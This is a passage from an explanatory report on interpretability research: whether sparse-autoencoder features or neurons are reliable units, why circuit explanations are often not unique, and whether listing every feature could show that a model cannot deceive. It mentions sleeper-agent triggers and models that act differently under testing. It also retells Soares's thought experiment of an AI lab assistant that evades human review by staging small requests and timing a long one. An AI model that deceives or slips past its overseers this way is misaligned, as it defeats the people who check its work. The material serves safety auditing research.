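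Much of the structure probably comes from the text itself. A random network passes on a scrambled record of which words are present, and a feature that fires on "Tuesday" is easy to describe whether or not the network can use that information. But Heap and colleagues found that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation. The experiment therefore shows that a high average score is poor evidence that an SAE has found what the model learned, not that SAE features are meaningless. A team that reports good scores for its labels should also report the scores the same procedure gives on a random network.

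### The case for neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs because they had given up on neurons. In 2022, Anthropic wrote that neurons in large language models rarely seemed to correspond to clean features. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Cammarata argues that the field gave up too early. He helped write some of the papers he criticizes.

If he is right, two of the three requirements are met almost automatically. A trained network has one fixed set of neurons, so the auditor has no seed or dictionary size to choose. Neurons leave no reconstruction error, because each block's output is exactly the sum of what its neurons add, and each neuron adds its activation multiplied by a fixed list of numbers. This does not cover attention heads. For neurons, the remaining question is whether each one does a single thing.

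The best-known evidence against that came from InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image model. In a 2020 paper, Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues presented one of its neurons, 4e:55, as responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now reads it as a detector of pointy objects, or more exactly of V shapes, such as the nose of a bullet train. Round shapes inhibit it. He first said "it's not a cat and car neuron", but according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised his essay on 30 October to make the softer claim that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

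Cammarata's general explanation for neurons that look polysemantic is recursive generalization. As a neuron develops during training, it grows offshoots, as a branch grows smaller branches. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up also detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Somebody who saw only the end result might think the neuron mixed unrelated things. Another neuron, in a frontier language model, fired on "pr", on some Bengali, and on some web addresses in Base64, which encodes text as apparently random characters. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali, and found "pr" in both.

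If superposition were the cause, by contrast, knowing which features share a neuron would tell a researcher almost nothing. Cammarata attributes the hard-to-interpret neurons in InceptionV1 to its architecture. Hardly any neurons in its last layer were interpretable, but when he retrained the model with ordinary architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, he judged 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, while the large ones had neurons for many specific kinds of car. This resembles the splitting of the San Francisco feature, so even interpretable neurons may give a unique list of features for one network without those features being atomic units.

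### How far the figures go

Besides the figure of about 70% for GPT-2 XL, Cammarata gives estimates for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. In recent language models, a neuron's activation can be negative as well as positive, and these two poles may do different jobs, so he counts them separately. By his estimate, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain mysterious. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3, but leaves the details to a companion paper.

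Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary, and he warns that the shares depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one thing. With 500 neurons and a result of 70%, sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. How one decides what counts as one meaning matters far more, and Cammarata judges generously. He says, in a passage quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, that when a neuron has several meanings, researchers should assume that those meanings belong together and still count it as a single unit. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda found this definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose and still considered several of the examples polysemantic.

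The newsletter Hyperdimensional explains the idea with an invented neuron that fires on red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and cigarette-wrapping machines, all of which come from Italy. But an ingenious person can find a theme for almost any list, so a theme should be judged by whether it predicts cases that nobody used to find it. The V shape does quite well on this test because it explains why the neuron it describes does not fire on snail shells or dobermanns. Other researchers divide neurons much more finely. In *NeuronScope* (2026), AI agents sorted the conditions that activate a neuron into clusters and found about five per neuron in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

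The figures also invite a comparison that they can't support.

| Model | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons whose description predicted their activations well | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a sample of 500 | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job | about 90% |

In 2023, GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron and then tried to simulate the neuron's activations from it. Only 1.7% of neurons scored at least 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. That is a harder test than deciding whether a neuron's strongest examples belong together, so Mowshowitz is right that the jump from 1.7% to 90% was not like for like. Counting poles instead of neurons also makes the result look better. If 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one job at each pole, and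 those may be two different jobs.

The idea was not new. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had reported that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as SAE features do, and had introduced a method for tracing circuits directly on neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained with different seeds and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons fired consistently on the same inputs as a counterpart in another model. So neurons also depend on a seed, though it is the network's training seed and not the auditor's. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), from the same month as Cammarata's essay, still assumes the older view that each neuron mixes many unrelated features.

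Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought it might go down as a major moment in scientific history. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks about acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The talks are a reason to give more weight to people outside both companies, though they are not evidence of whether Cammarata is right.

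The most important objection for safety is that danger can come from how a network combines neurons, which descriptions of individual neurons would miss even if every figure were correct. Nanda illustrates this with a joke about a pointy-object neuron and a sock neuron. For a more serious example, one neuron might mean "this looks like a test" and another "the user is asking about the logs". It would be fine for a model to represent both, but later layers might do something dangerous when both are active, and a description of either neuron alone wouldn't reveal it. Cammarata doesn't really deny this. He expects the building blocks of deception to have a fine structure that people can learn only by looking inside the network, and he thinks understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding just the parts that matter for safety.

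Problems could also remain among the neurons he can't yet explain. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so 2% to 4% of the poles is roughly 65,000 to 130,000.

### The companion paper and a test at Anthropic

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer Alibaba model, and asked what a neuron does in the circuits it belongs to instead of whether it has one meaning. They traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped the results into what they call modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

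They also found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. This supports Cammarata's decision to concentrate on strong activations, at least for ordinary text. But the error is an average over many passages, so a sleeper agent that waits for a rare trigger would barely affect it.

AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used the descriptions to guess whether a neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That is an easy comparison for a neuron about Colorado, because most random passages don't mention Colorado. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which damages the network's predictions, and then filled in activations simulated from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage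 that any such repair could undo. That is much better than the field's results in 2023, but it leaves about a quarter of the repairable effect unexplained.

The paper is more cautious than the essay's title. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for tornadoes. An auditor would most want to know about such rare modes.

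The closest thing to an outside check is Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which came from Anthropic's fellows programme on 23 November. It didn't repeat Cammarata's audit, but looked at what each neuron contributes to a model's output instead of what makes it fire. It found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. This doesn't rule out a neuron contributing unrelated concepts in different cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name John both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs have nothing in common except the name, which is also its output. A researcher might therefore call it polysemantic when sorting neurons by their inputs, but would not when sorting them by their outputs.

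In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same pair tested neurons on safety tasks. Neurons chosen for the purpose generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had deliberately altered. Neurons are therefore a useful tool that takes little compute, even if they aren't the one correct set of units.

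### Training networks to be sparse

Another response is to train networks that have clean units instead of looking for them in existing networks. Barez and colleagues class this as interpretability by design. The leading example is *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then connects to only a few others, so it can't easily take part in many unrelated computations.

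The team gave the models simple tasks, such as closing a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and removed parts of the network until only the circuit needed for the task remained. The quotation mark circuit has only a handful of units. Two neurons near the start of the network detect the opening mark and classify it as single or double, and one attention head near the end copies the type from that earlier position. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with similar prediction error. People can follow such a circuit from start to finish, which is rare in this field.

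Gao and colleagues estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and they couldn't scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. No company would build a frontier model that way. The researchers therefore also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations, hoping that the sparse model's circuits would explain the ordinary model's behaviour. The results were preliminary, and the maps bring back the approximation error that a network with clean units would avoid.

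## Whether an explanation of a behaviour can be shown to be right

Even if each unit in a network had one clear meaning, researchers would still have to work out what the units do together. To explain a behaviour with a circuit, they have to show that certain parts of the network produce it and that each part plays the role the explanation gives it. They have tests for both claims, but explanations that contradict each other often pass the same tests.

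### How researchers find and test a circuit

Much circuit research uses one small task, in which a language model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". To find the circuit, a researcher collects a few hundred such sentences and pairs each with a corrupted version that lacks the clue to the answer, for example because no name appears twice. The researcher then takes each connection between the model's attention heads and neuron blocks in turn and replaces its value with the one from the corrupted sentence, while the rest of the model runs as normal. If the prediction barely changes, the researcher drops the connection. A popular algorithm called ACDC automates this, keeping only the connections whose replacement changes the prediction by more than a chosen threshold. Finally, the researcher gives the remaining parts roles, such as "finds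 the repeated name".

An explanation can go wrong at any step, starting with the choice of examples. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the circuit a standard method finds for "African crocodile" in an image model included a neuron for birds, presumably because birds appeared in some of the crocodile photographs.

The result also depends on what the researcher puts in place of a removed part. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small Alibaba model, ten questions about capital cities with two options each, and picked the twelve neurons that seemed to matter most. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons did almost nothing. Many demonstrations run only this kind of test. But when Yavuz instead replaced the twelve neurons' values with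 those from other capital questions, the lead hardly changed, because their activations are nearly the same on every question. The model needs these neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that they help it pick the right city.

Removing a part can also disturb the rest of the system, which can make the part look more important than it is. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing one song region in a zebra finch also upsets circuits downstream, which disrupts its singing at once, but a bird with a permanent lesion in that region recovers. In language models, a part can also look less important than it is, because later parts sometimes compensate when researchers disable an attention head.

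Studies usually test a finished circuit by keeping its connections intact, giving everything else corrupted values, and checking whether the model still answers correctly. But most use a looser version of this test that keeps every outgoing connection from any component in the circuit, including connections the circuit-finding algorithm had dropped. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran both versions on the same circuits and found that the looser one raised measured accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

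Researchers usually infer the role of a part of a model from the inputs that activate it most strongly. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which Hendrycks and Hiscott cite, shows how this can fail. Among questions from Quora, one neuron in BERT's final layer responded most strongly to those about the meaning of a song. Among Wikipedia passages, its top sentences described events and began with a date. In novels, its top sentences had a character taking something out of a pocket or bag. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have been confident in a wrong description.

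The team then had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences strongly activated a neuron or were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the strongly activating sets but only 14% of the random ones. Neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Random directions in BERT's activations yielded patterns just as often as neurons did, so the patterns can't all reflect what a neuron is for. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each dataset covers only a small part of the language, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction will resemble each other. These neurons are entries in BERT's final summary of a sentence, unlike the ones Cammarata studies, so the result doesn't count directly against him. It is still a reason to test every description of a neuron on several datasets.

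### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Careless testing might explain all these errors. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether strict testing would leave only one explanation, using networks small enough to try every candidate circuit.

The paper's main example is a network with two inputs, two layers of three neurons each, and one output. It was trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". An explanation should identify which way the network uses and where each step happens.

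The team ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they searched for every way of labelling its neurons as logic gates that matched their activations, and found 536 on average, or about 45,500 explanations in all.

Two different labels can fit one neuron's activations perfectly. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, a and b, so it outputs 0 when both are 0, 1 when only one is 1, and 2 when both are 1. If we count any output above 0.5 as "on", the neuron computes "a or b", but if we set the threshold at 1.5, it computes "a and b". The labels of later neurons must be consistent with this choice, which rules out some combinations of labels but leaves hundreds.

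Researchers can also work in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching the network for it. To test a match, they change an intermediate value in the algorithm, make the matching change in the network, and check that both give the same output. Méloux and colleagues tried two of the 56 XOR algorithms they had counted. Both passed perfectly, at a total of 159 places in the network. So a perfect score on this causal test doesn't show that a network uses one algorithm rather than another.

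Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of labelled circuits from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't single one out either. More encouragingly, networks that had to learn several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Frontier models learn an enormous number of tasks, so they might be more constrained than the toy networks. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

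### Do the alternatives differ in trained language models?

Nobody can check every candidate explanation of a language model's behaviour, but three studies from 2026 compared enough of them to show that the problem also occurs outside toy models. The studies reach different conclusions about how serious it is.

Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. Given "A B C D ... A B C", the model should write "D". The team ran ACDC three times per model on each of five sets of prompts: common words, rare words, two frequency bands in between, and a mixture. This gave 75 circuits. In the largest model, circuits from different bands shared only 37% of their connections. Someone who compared one circuit for rare words with one for common words might well conclude that the model handles them separately.

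Much of the difference between the circuits ACDC finds for different bands comes from rerunning the algorithm, since even two circuits from the same band shared only 39% of their connections. Connections that ACDC picked for just one band helped 81% to 97% as much on the other bands as on their own. In the four larger models, the connections that most bands had in common recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. The researchers also swapped internal states between prompts from different bands, and the model copied the word from the swapped-in prompt at least 94% of the time. They conclude that ACDC picks one of many equivalent sets of connections, rather than separate mechanisms for each band. To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, they trained small models that use separate parts for two rules, and the tests detected the separation.

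The alternatives aren't perfect substitutes, though. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words scored 92% on more common words, but circuits from more common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. The team thinks this is because the rare-word circuits are larger.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) held the model and task fixed, using GPT-2 small and the John and Mary task, and varied the analyst's choices. There were seven, including how to corrupt the sentences, what to put in place of removed parts and how to score a circuit, and every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement, of the kind a company might file with a regulator, about which layers are responsible and how widely the work is spread. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the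 time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers. Standardising the scoring method, the most influential choice, only reduced the disagreement to 59%.

Mahale argues that these circuits can't be equivalent, because equivalent circuits would succeed and fail on the same sentences. Pairs of these circuits did so only 60% of the time, hardly more than chance given how often each circuit was right. The median pair shared 4% of its connections.

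Some of this is less damning than it sounds, because the circuits vary so much in size. A third of them have 10 connections and more than a quarter have 10,000. Even if a 10-connection circuit lay entirely inside a 10,000-connection one, their overlap would be 0.1%. Accuracy ranged from 51% for the weakest circuit sizes to 95% for the strongest, and guessing between two names would give 50%. Circuits that barely do the task will fail on different sentences. Two circuits that are each right 95% of the time would agree on about 90% of sentences even if their mistakes were unrelated, so agreement close to chance doesn't show that they work differently. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only on which layers they point to, the disagreement fell to 27%, against 38% for random circuits, which is still poor for an audit.

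The two studies probably conflict less than Mahale suggests. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept one method and changed the inputs, while Mahale changed the method. Bayat Makou's own data show how much the method matters. In the larger models, ACDC's circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while a rival algorithm's circuits with the same number of connections recovered only 2% to 15%. A good method may well find interchangeable circuits, but published software includes many options that find bad ones. Mahale's result also covers only one small model and one task.

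Goodfire showed that Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about the Lion King with "Scar", and that removing a group of 18 neurons makes it answer "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons left the probability of "Scar" at 91%. Yavuz tested whether such a group is the only one that would have this effect, using three models with one to two billion weights and two-step questions, such as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz selected twelve neurons and replaced their values with the ones they have when the model is asked only the first step ("which country is the Eiffel Tower in?"). This changed the answer from "Paris" to "France", or the equivalent, on 28 of 32 questions. Replacing the values of random neurons never did this.

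Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. On 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened on 13 of the 15 questions where the model was less confident and on 4 of the 13 where it was more confident, although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. Either subset can change the answer, but this doesn't mean that they hold the same information. Overwriting the neurons with values from an unrelated question also damaged the answer considerably.

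### A mechanism the stand-in lacks

Many explanations, including attribution graphs, describe a replacement model that is easier to read than the original. Two networks can give the same outputs by different algorithms, so the replacement may contain circuits that the original lacks, or miss circuits that the original has. Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem.

Suppose an auditor searches a replacement model for a deception circuit and finds none. The auditor can conclude that the replacement has no such circuit that the search could detect, but the original model may still have one. The replacement learns to match the original only on average, so it can easily miss a mechanism that the original rarely uses. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) warned that common approaches to interpretability can mislead in this way. In Anani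 and colleagues' summary of the problem, an explanation can look faithful on the data that researchers used to find it but fail on other data.

Researchers can check what they find in a replacement by intervening on the original model, as Anthropic did with the "rabbit" concept. But this tests only the mechanisms they have found, not any that the replacement left out. Barez and colleagues suggest training replacements to respond to interventions as the original does. They would also like a theoretical bound on how far the two computations can differ when their activations match closely. If researchers had a tight enough bound, finding nothing in a replacement would be real evidence about the original model.

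### Sharper tests and stability guarantees

One reply to these objections is that researchers need better experiments. Hu and colleagues distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does. To show what a part does, researchers should say what operation they think it performs and then look for a prediction that rival accounts don't share. In Yavuz's work on questions about capitals, the result of zeroing the neurons fitted both the idea that they store the answer and the idea that they provide a constant background signal. Giving the neurons values from other questions distinguished between these ideas.

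Some researchers worry that the interventions themselves create illusions. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that changing part of a network's activations can open a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, so the output changes as predicted even though the explanation is wrong. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answered that explanations everybody would find sensible also count as illusions under this definition, and that the cases Makelov's team saw in practice came from how they trained and evaluated the method. According to Méloux and colleagues, part of the reply was that such an explanation remains useful if it lets people predict and control the model. That's a fair defence if the goal is control, but making it means conceding that the explanation might misdescribe the mechanism.

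Anani and colleagues offer a guarantee that a circuit doesn't depend on a few examples. They run any discovery algorithm many times, each time on a random subset of the examples. They keep the parts that the algorithm picks in nearly every run, reject those it almost never picks, and leave the rest undecided. Suppose each run drops any given example with a probability of 90%, and a part must appear in more than 95% of runs to be kept. If someone changes five examples, 59% of runs will drop all five (0.9⁵ = 0.59), so the change won't affect those runs. The part's share of runs can therefore fall by at most 41 percentage points, from 95% to 54%, and the algorithm will still pick it in a majority of runs.

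Certifying circuits seems to help in practice. On unfamiliar kinds of images, certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones, and the crocodile circuit no longer included the bird neuron. In GPT-2 small, certified circuits needed up to 80% fewer connections for the same accuracy or better. But the guarantee covers only changes to the examples. If an algorithm makes the same mistake on every subset, the certified circuit will contain the mistake. In Mahale's study, redrawing the sample of sentences explained almost none of the disagreement between statements, and most of that disagreement would remain if analysts certified their circuits but still chose different methods.

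### When several descriptions are true

Another reply is that explanations can differ without any of them being wrong. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Similarly, we can work out from the value of the neuron that adds up its inputs both whether "a or b" is true and whether "a and b" is true, so both labels correctly describe what it represents. The open question is which of the two the rest of the network uses.

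Hu and colleagues suggest that the stable part of an explanation may lie at a higher level than individual components. Two programs can sort a list by the same procedure without sharing a line of code. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, developed a way to test whether two models share a procedure without having to identify it. They make variants of each model by altering the parts that don't affect the behaviour, and compare internal representations. If the two models share a procedure, the representations of a variant of the first should be about as similar to the second model's as to the first's.

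They tried this on models they had built to decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some models sorted the list and others counted duplicates. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sorting models scored 0.01 against the counting models and 0.43 against each other. On the John and Mary task, Pythia models of very different sizes matched each other, with an average score of 0.73, and so did GPT-2 models, with an average of 0.92. The average between the two families was 0.13. If this holds up, researchers could sometimes explain a small model and apply the explanation to a large one. However, the method relied on circuits from earlier studies to decide which parts to alter, so any mistakes in those circuits carry over.

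### Which safety uses need a single right explanation

An explanation doesn't have to be unique to reveal a danger. If an auditor finds a circuit behind a sleeper agent's insecure code, and shows in the original model that changing the circuit changes the code, it doesn't matter whether 84 other circuits would explain the behaviour equally well. Monitors only have to predict what a model will do, and steering only has to change it, so neither needs a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues advise researchers to say explicitly what an explanation is for, which would settle many of these disputes.

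Uniqueness matters when two explanations fit all the test results but predict different behaviour elsewhere. A model might refuse to help with a cyberattack because it recognises the harm, or because it recognises that it is being tested. Both explanations fit its behaviour during testing, but only the first suggests that it would also refuse outside testing. An auditor needs an experiment that can distinguish the two, such as suppressing the model's representation of being tested and checking whether it still refuses. The auditor doesn't need to know exactly which connections are involved.

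If a lab finds a different circuit after further training, the model may not have changed, because repeated extractions from the same model can also give different circuits. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three extraction runs on the same kind of prompt. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the extraction several times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

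Ruling out a behaviour is harder still. If two separate groups of neurons can each produce the same answer, disabling one may leave the other working. To claim that a model cannot deceive, a lab would have to account for every route to deception, including any that the model never used during testing.

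## Whether listing every feature could establish safety

To account for every route to deception, a lab would have to cover the whole model at once. The best-known proposal for doing that is enumerative safety, in which the lab would list all of the model's features and use the list to show that the model can't do certain dangerous things.

### Why a complete list looked promising

The proposal goes back to Anthropic's 2022 work on superposition in the Transformer Circuits Thread. The team wanted to be able to say that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. Chris Olah, a team member, pointed out in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) that machine learning doesn't normally support such claims. Researchers typically measure average performance on typical inputs, but a claim of "never" must hold for every input, including the worst case and inputs unlike anything in training.

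Nobody can test every input or look at every internal state. Even if each neuron in a layer of 1,000 could only be on or off, the layer would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states. But if all those states are combinations of the same features, and researchers can understand each feature independently, a finite list of features covers states that no test has produced. In Olah's words, a complete set of features might provide "a hook to enumerate over". It might also reveal dangers nobody had thought to look for.

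The proponents were cautious about this. Anthropic's team said that any model that represents the world will represent deception too, so showing that a model has no "deceptive behavior" feature wasn't really the goal. They hoped to show something subtler, such as that the deception features play no part in certain circuits. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative, and thought it would require solving both superposition and the problem of scale.

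### Gun detectors in safe models

In a 2023 essay, Segerie argues that enumerative safety is bound to fail, mainly because a feature isn't good or bad in itself. If part of an image model responds to guns, the model might be dangerous, or it might just recognise them, as an airport scanner should. He compares features to atoms, since we learn little about a compound's danger from knowing which atoms it contains. Sodium and chlorine are both hazardous, but together they make table salt.

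Segerie adds that people worry about high-level abilities such as hacking or situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances). Situational awareness probably draws on features for the date, the location and what the user needs. A lab couldn't remove these features without making the model worse at its job.

This argument defeats the simple version of enumerative safety, which Anthropic's team had already rejected. The subtler version survives but is much harder to carry out. Suppose a lab wants to show that a customer-service model's deception features play no part in composing its answers. Even an honest model has to use its concept of deception to warn a customer about a phishing email, so the claim would be false. The lab would have to determine whether the model was using the concept to describe a lie or to construct one, which a list of features doesn't show.

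The context in which a feature fires can supply some of the information that a list of features lacks. A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggested raising an alarm if bioengineering concepts are active while a model writes a cake recipe. This seems a sensible way to monitor a model, but it depends on when a feature fires, so it works only while the model is running and can't certify the model as safe in advance.

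Segerie also notes that researchers had already used automated methods to label the neurons of image models, and he saw no sign that the labels had changed how anyone makes those models more robust. The labels have improved a lot since 2023, so this precedent is weaker evidence now than it was then.

### Half a trillion pairs

Features that are harmless individually can also be dangerous in combination. A million features make about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs and 1.7 × 10¹⁷ triples. At one cent each, checking the pairs would cost $5 billion, and checking the triples would cost $1.7 quadrillion.

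An auditor could save most of that money by checking only the pairs that fire together on real text, but this would miss rare combinations. If two features each fire on one token in a million, independently of each other, they coincide about once in a trillion tokens. An audit that used 10 million tokens would almost certainly miss that pair, but a model that processed a trillion tokens for its users would encounter it about once. An attacker might also produce the combination on purpose. Reading the connections from the weights would only partly avoid the sampling problem, because attention heads connect positions differently on every input.

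Olah hoped that structure among features would make their number manageable. Features often come in families. For example, Anthropic's researchers had found neurons that each seemed to detect a particular word in a particular language, and the phrase "word X in language Y" describes all of them. He compared this to a large database, which people can understand without reading every entry because they know how it is organised. Families would save labour only if their members behave alike, which an auditor would have to check.

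### Deception without a deceptive part

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, argues that a system can deceive people even if none of its parts is deceptive. He calls this deep deceptiveness and illustrates it with a story about an AI that designs experiments for a human-run biology lab.

In the story, the developers have trained the AI against deception, and it has learned an internal filter that shuts down deceptive thoughts. The AI learns from its records that long sets of instructions lead to long delays. The delays occur because people review the instructions and sometimes reject them, but the developers kept the rejections out of training. From this data, the AI estimates a chance of more than 1% that its next set of instructions, which is very long, will block the lab for 200 years.

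The AI starts looking for ways to avoid the delay, but the filter stops its reasoning whenever it gets close to avoiding human review. A general routine for getting unstuck then translates the problem into an abstract graph, the same format the AI uses for strategy games and network routing. The operators are points, and numbers on the connections show how carefully each one tends to check. By searching the graph, the AI finds a way around its overseers using only ordinary problem-solving. It can send a dozen or so small requests first, then submit the long one on a particular weekday. The filter has never worked on graphs, and making it do so might damage the AI's ability to play games.

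Soares says the details are fanciful. He claims that deception keeps appearing because it would help the AI reach its goals, a fact about the world that any good enough problem-solver can discover. Training the AI not to combine useful methods in new ways would cripple it.

A list of this AI's features would include graph search, scheduling and weekdays, and an auditor could reasonably approve them all. So the story is a good argument against judging a model by its parts. It is a weaker argument against interpretability in general, because the graph represents the operators and how carefully they check. Someone who traced that computation and worked out what the points stood for could see what the search was for. But the auditor would have to do that while the AI was running, since the plan doesn't exist before then. The story is also a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how often such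 combinations would arise. Soares thinks preventing them is possible in principle but would take a much deeper understanding of the AI's reasoning than most people expect.

Plans can also depend on things outside the network. Segerie gives the example of a system that looks up a recipe book and follows it. Its features would be those for reading and following instructions, but whether it was dangerous would depend on the book. This matters more now that AI agents keep notes and use outside tools. The part outside the network may be easier to inspect, though. Another commenter on Nanda's essay observed that many agents store their information in plain English, and that developers can choose to keep it that way. People could then read the notes, but a list of features wouldn't help them do so.

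### The unexplained remainder

A list built from a sparse autoencoder also omits whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, which was up to 35% of the variance for Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers call this remainder "dark matter."

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, used SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B to study the error e = h − ĥ, where h is an activation and ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. They looked for the matrix B that brings Bh closest to e, to measure how much of the error is a linear function of the activations.

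Suppose an SAE trained on the toy network has learned cat but not bread. A passage about bread at strength 5 produces the activations (3, −4). The SAE reconstructs none of this, so its error is (3, −4). We can predict that error exactly by multiplying the bread reading, 5, by the bread direction, (0.6, −0.8). So if an SAE only lacks some features, a linear formula can predict much of its error, and a bigger dictionary should reduce it.

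The linear formula predicted about half of the error, ranging from 15% to 72% across SAEs. The rest, which the team calls nonlinear error, stayed roughly the same size in the middle layers of the Gemma models even when dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude, if the number of active features was held fixed. In some other layers it shrank a little. A better method of choosing which features to activate reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

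The team then trained new SAEs on each part. The one for the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability tests. These modest differences fit the team's hypothesis that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features, but they don't prove it. Putting the nonlinear part back improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so it isn't just noise, but nobody can say what it represents.

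*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained only on clinical text, for Gemma 2 9B, had less error than general-purpose SAEs, though a larger share of that error was nonlinear. That is a good tradeoff for someone studying a medical model, but Anthropic's team warned in 2022 that safety claims need accounts that hold for all inputs, including ones unlike the training data.

The variance that an SAE leaves unexplained could easily include rare behaviours, because variance is a poor measure of importance. A feature that fires on one token in a million and accounts for 10% of the variance on that token contributes about a ten-millionth of the total variance. An SAE could therefore explain 99.9% of the variance and still miss 10,000 such features, any of which might respond to a hidden trigger.

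Working with neurons avoids the reconstruction error but moves the gap into the descriptions, which were still incomplete in Tigges and colleagues' test.

### Running only the understood part

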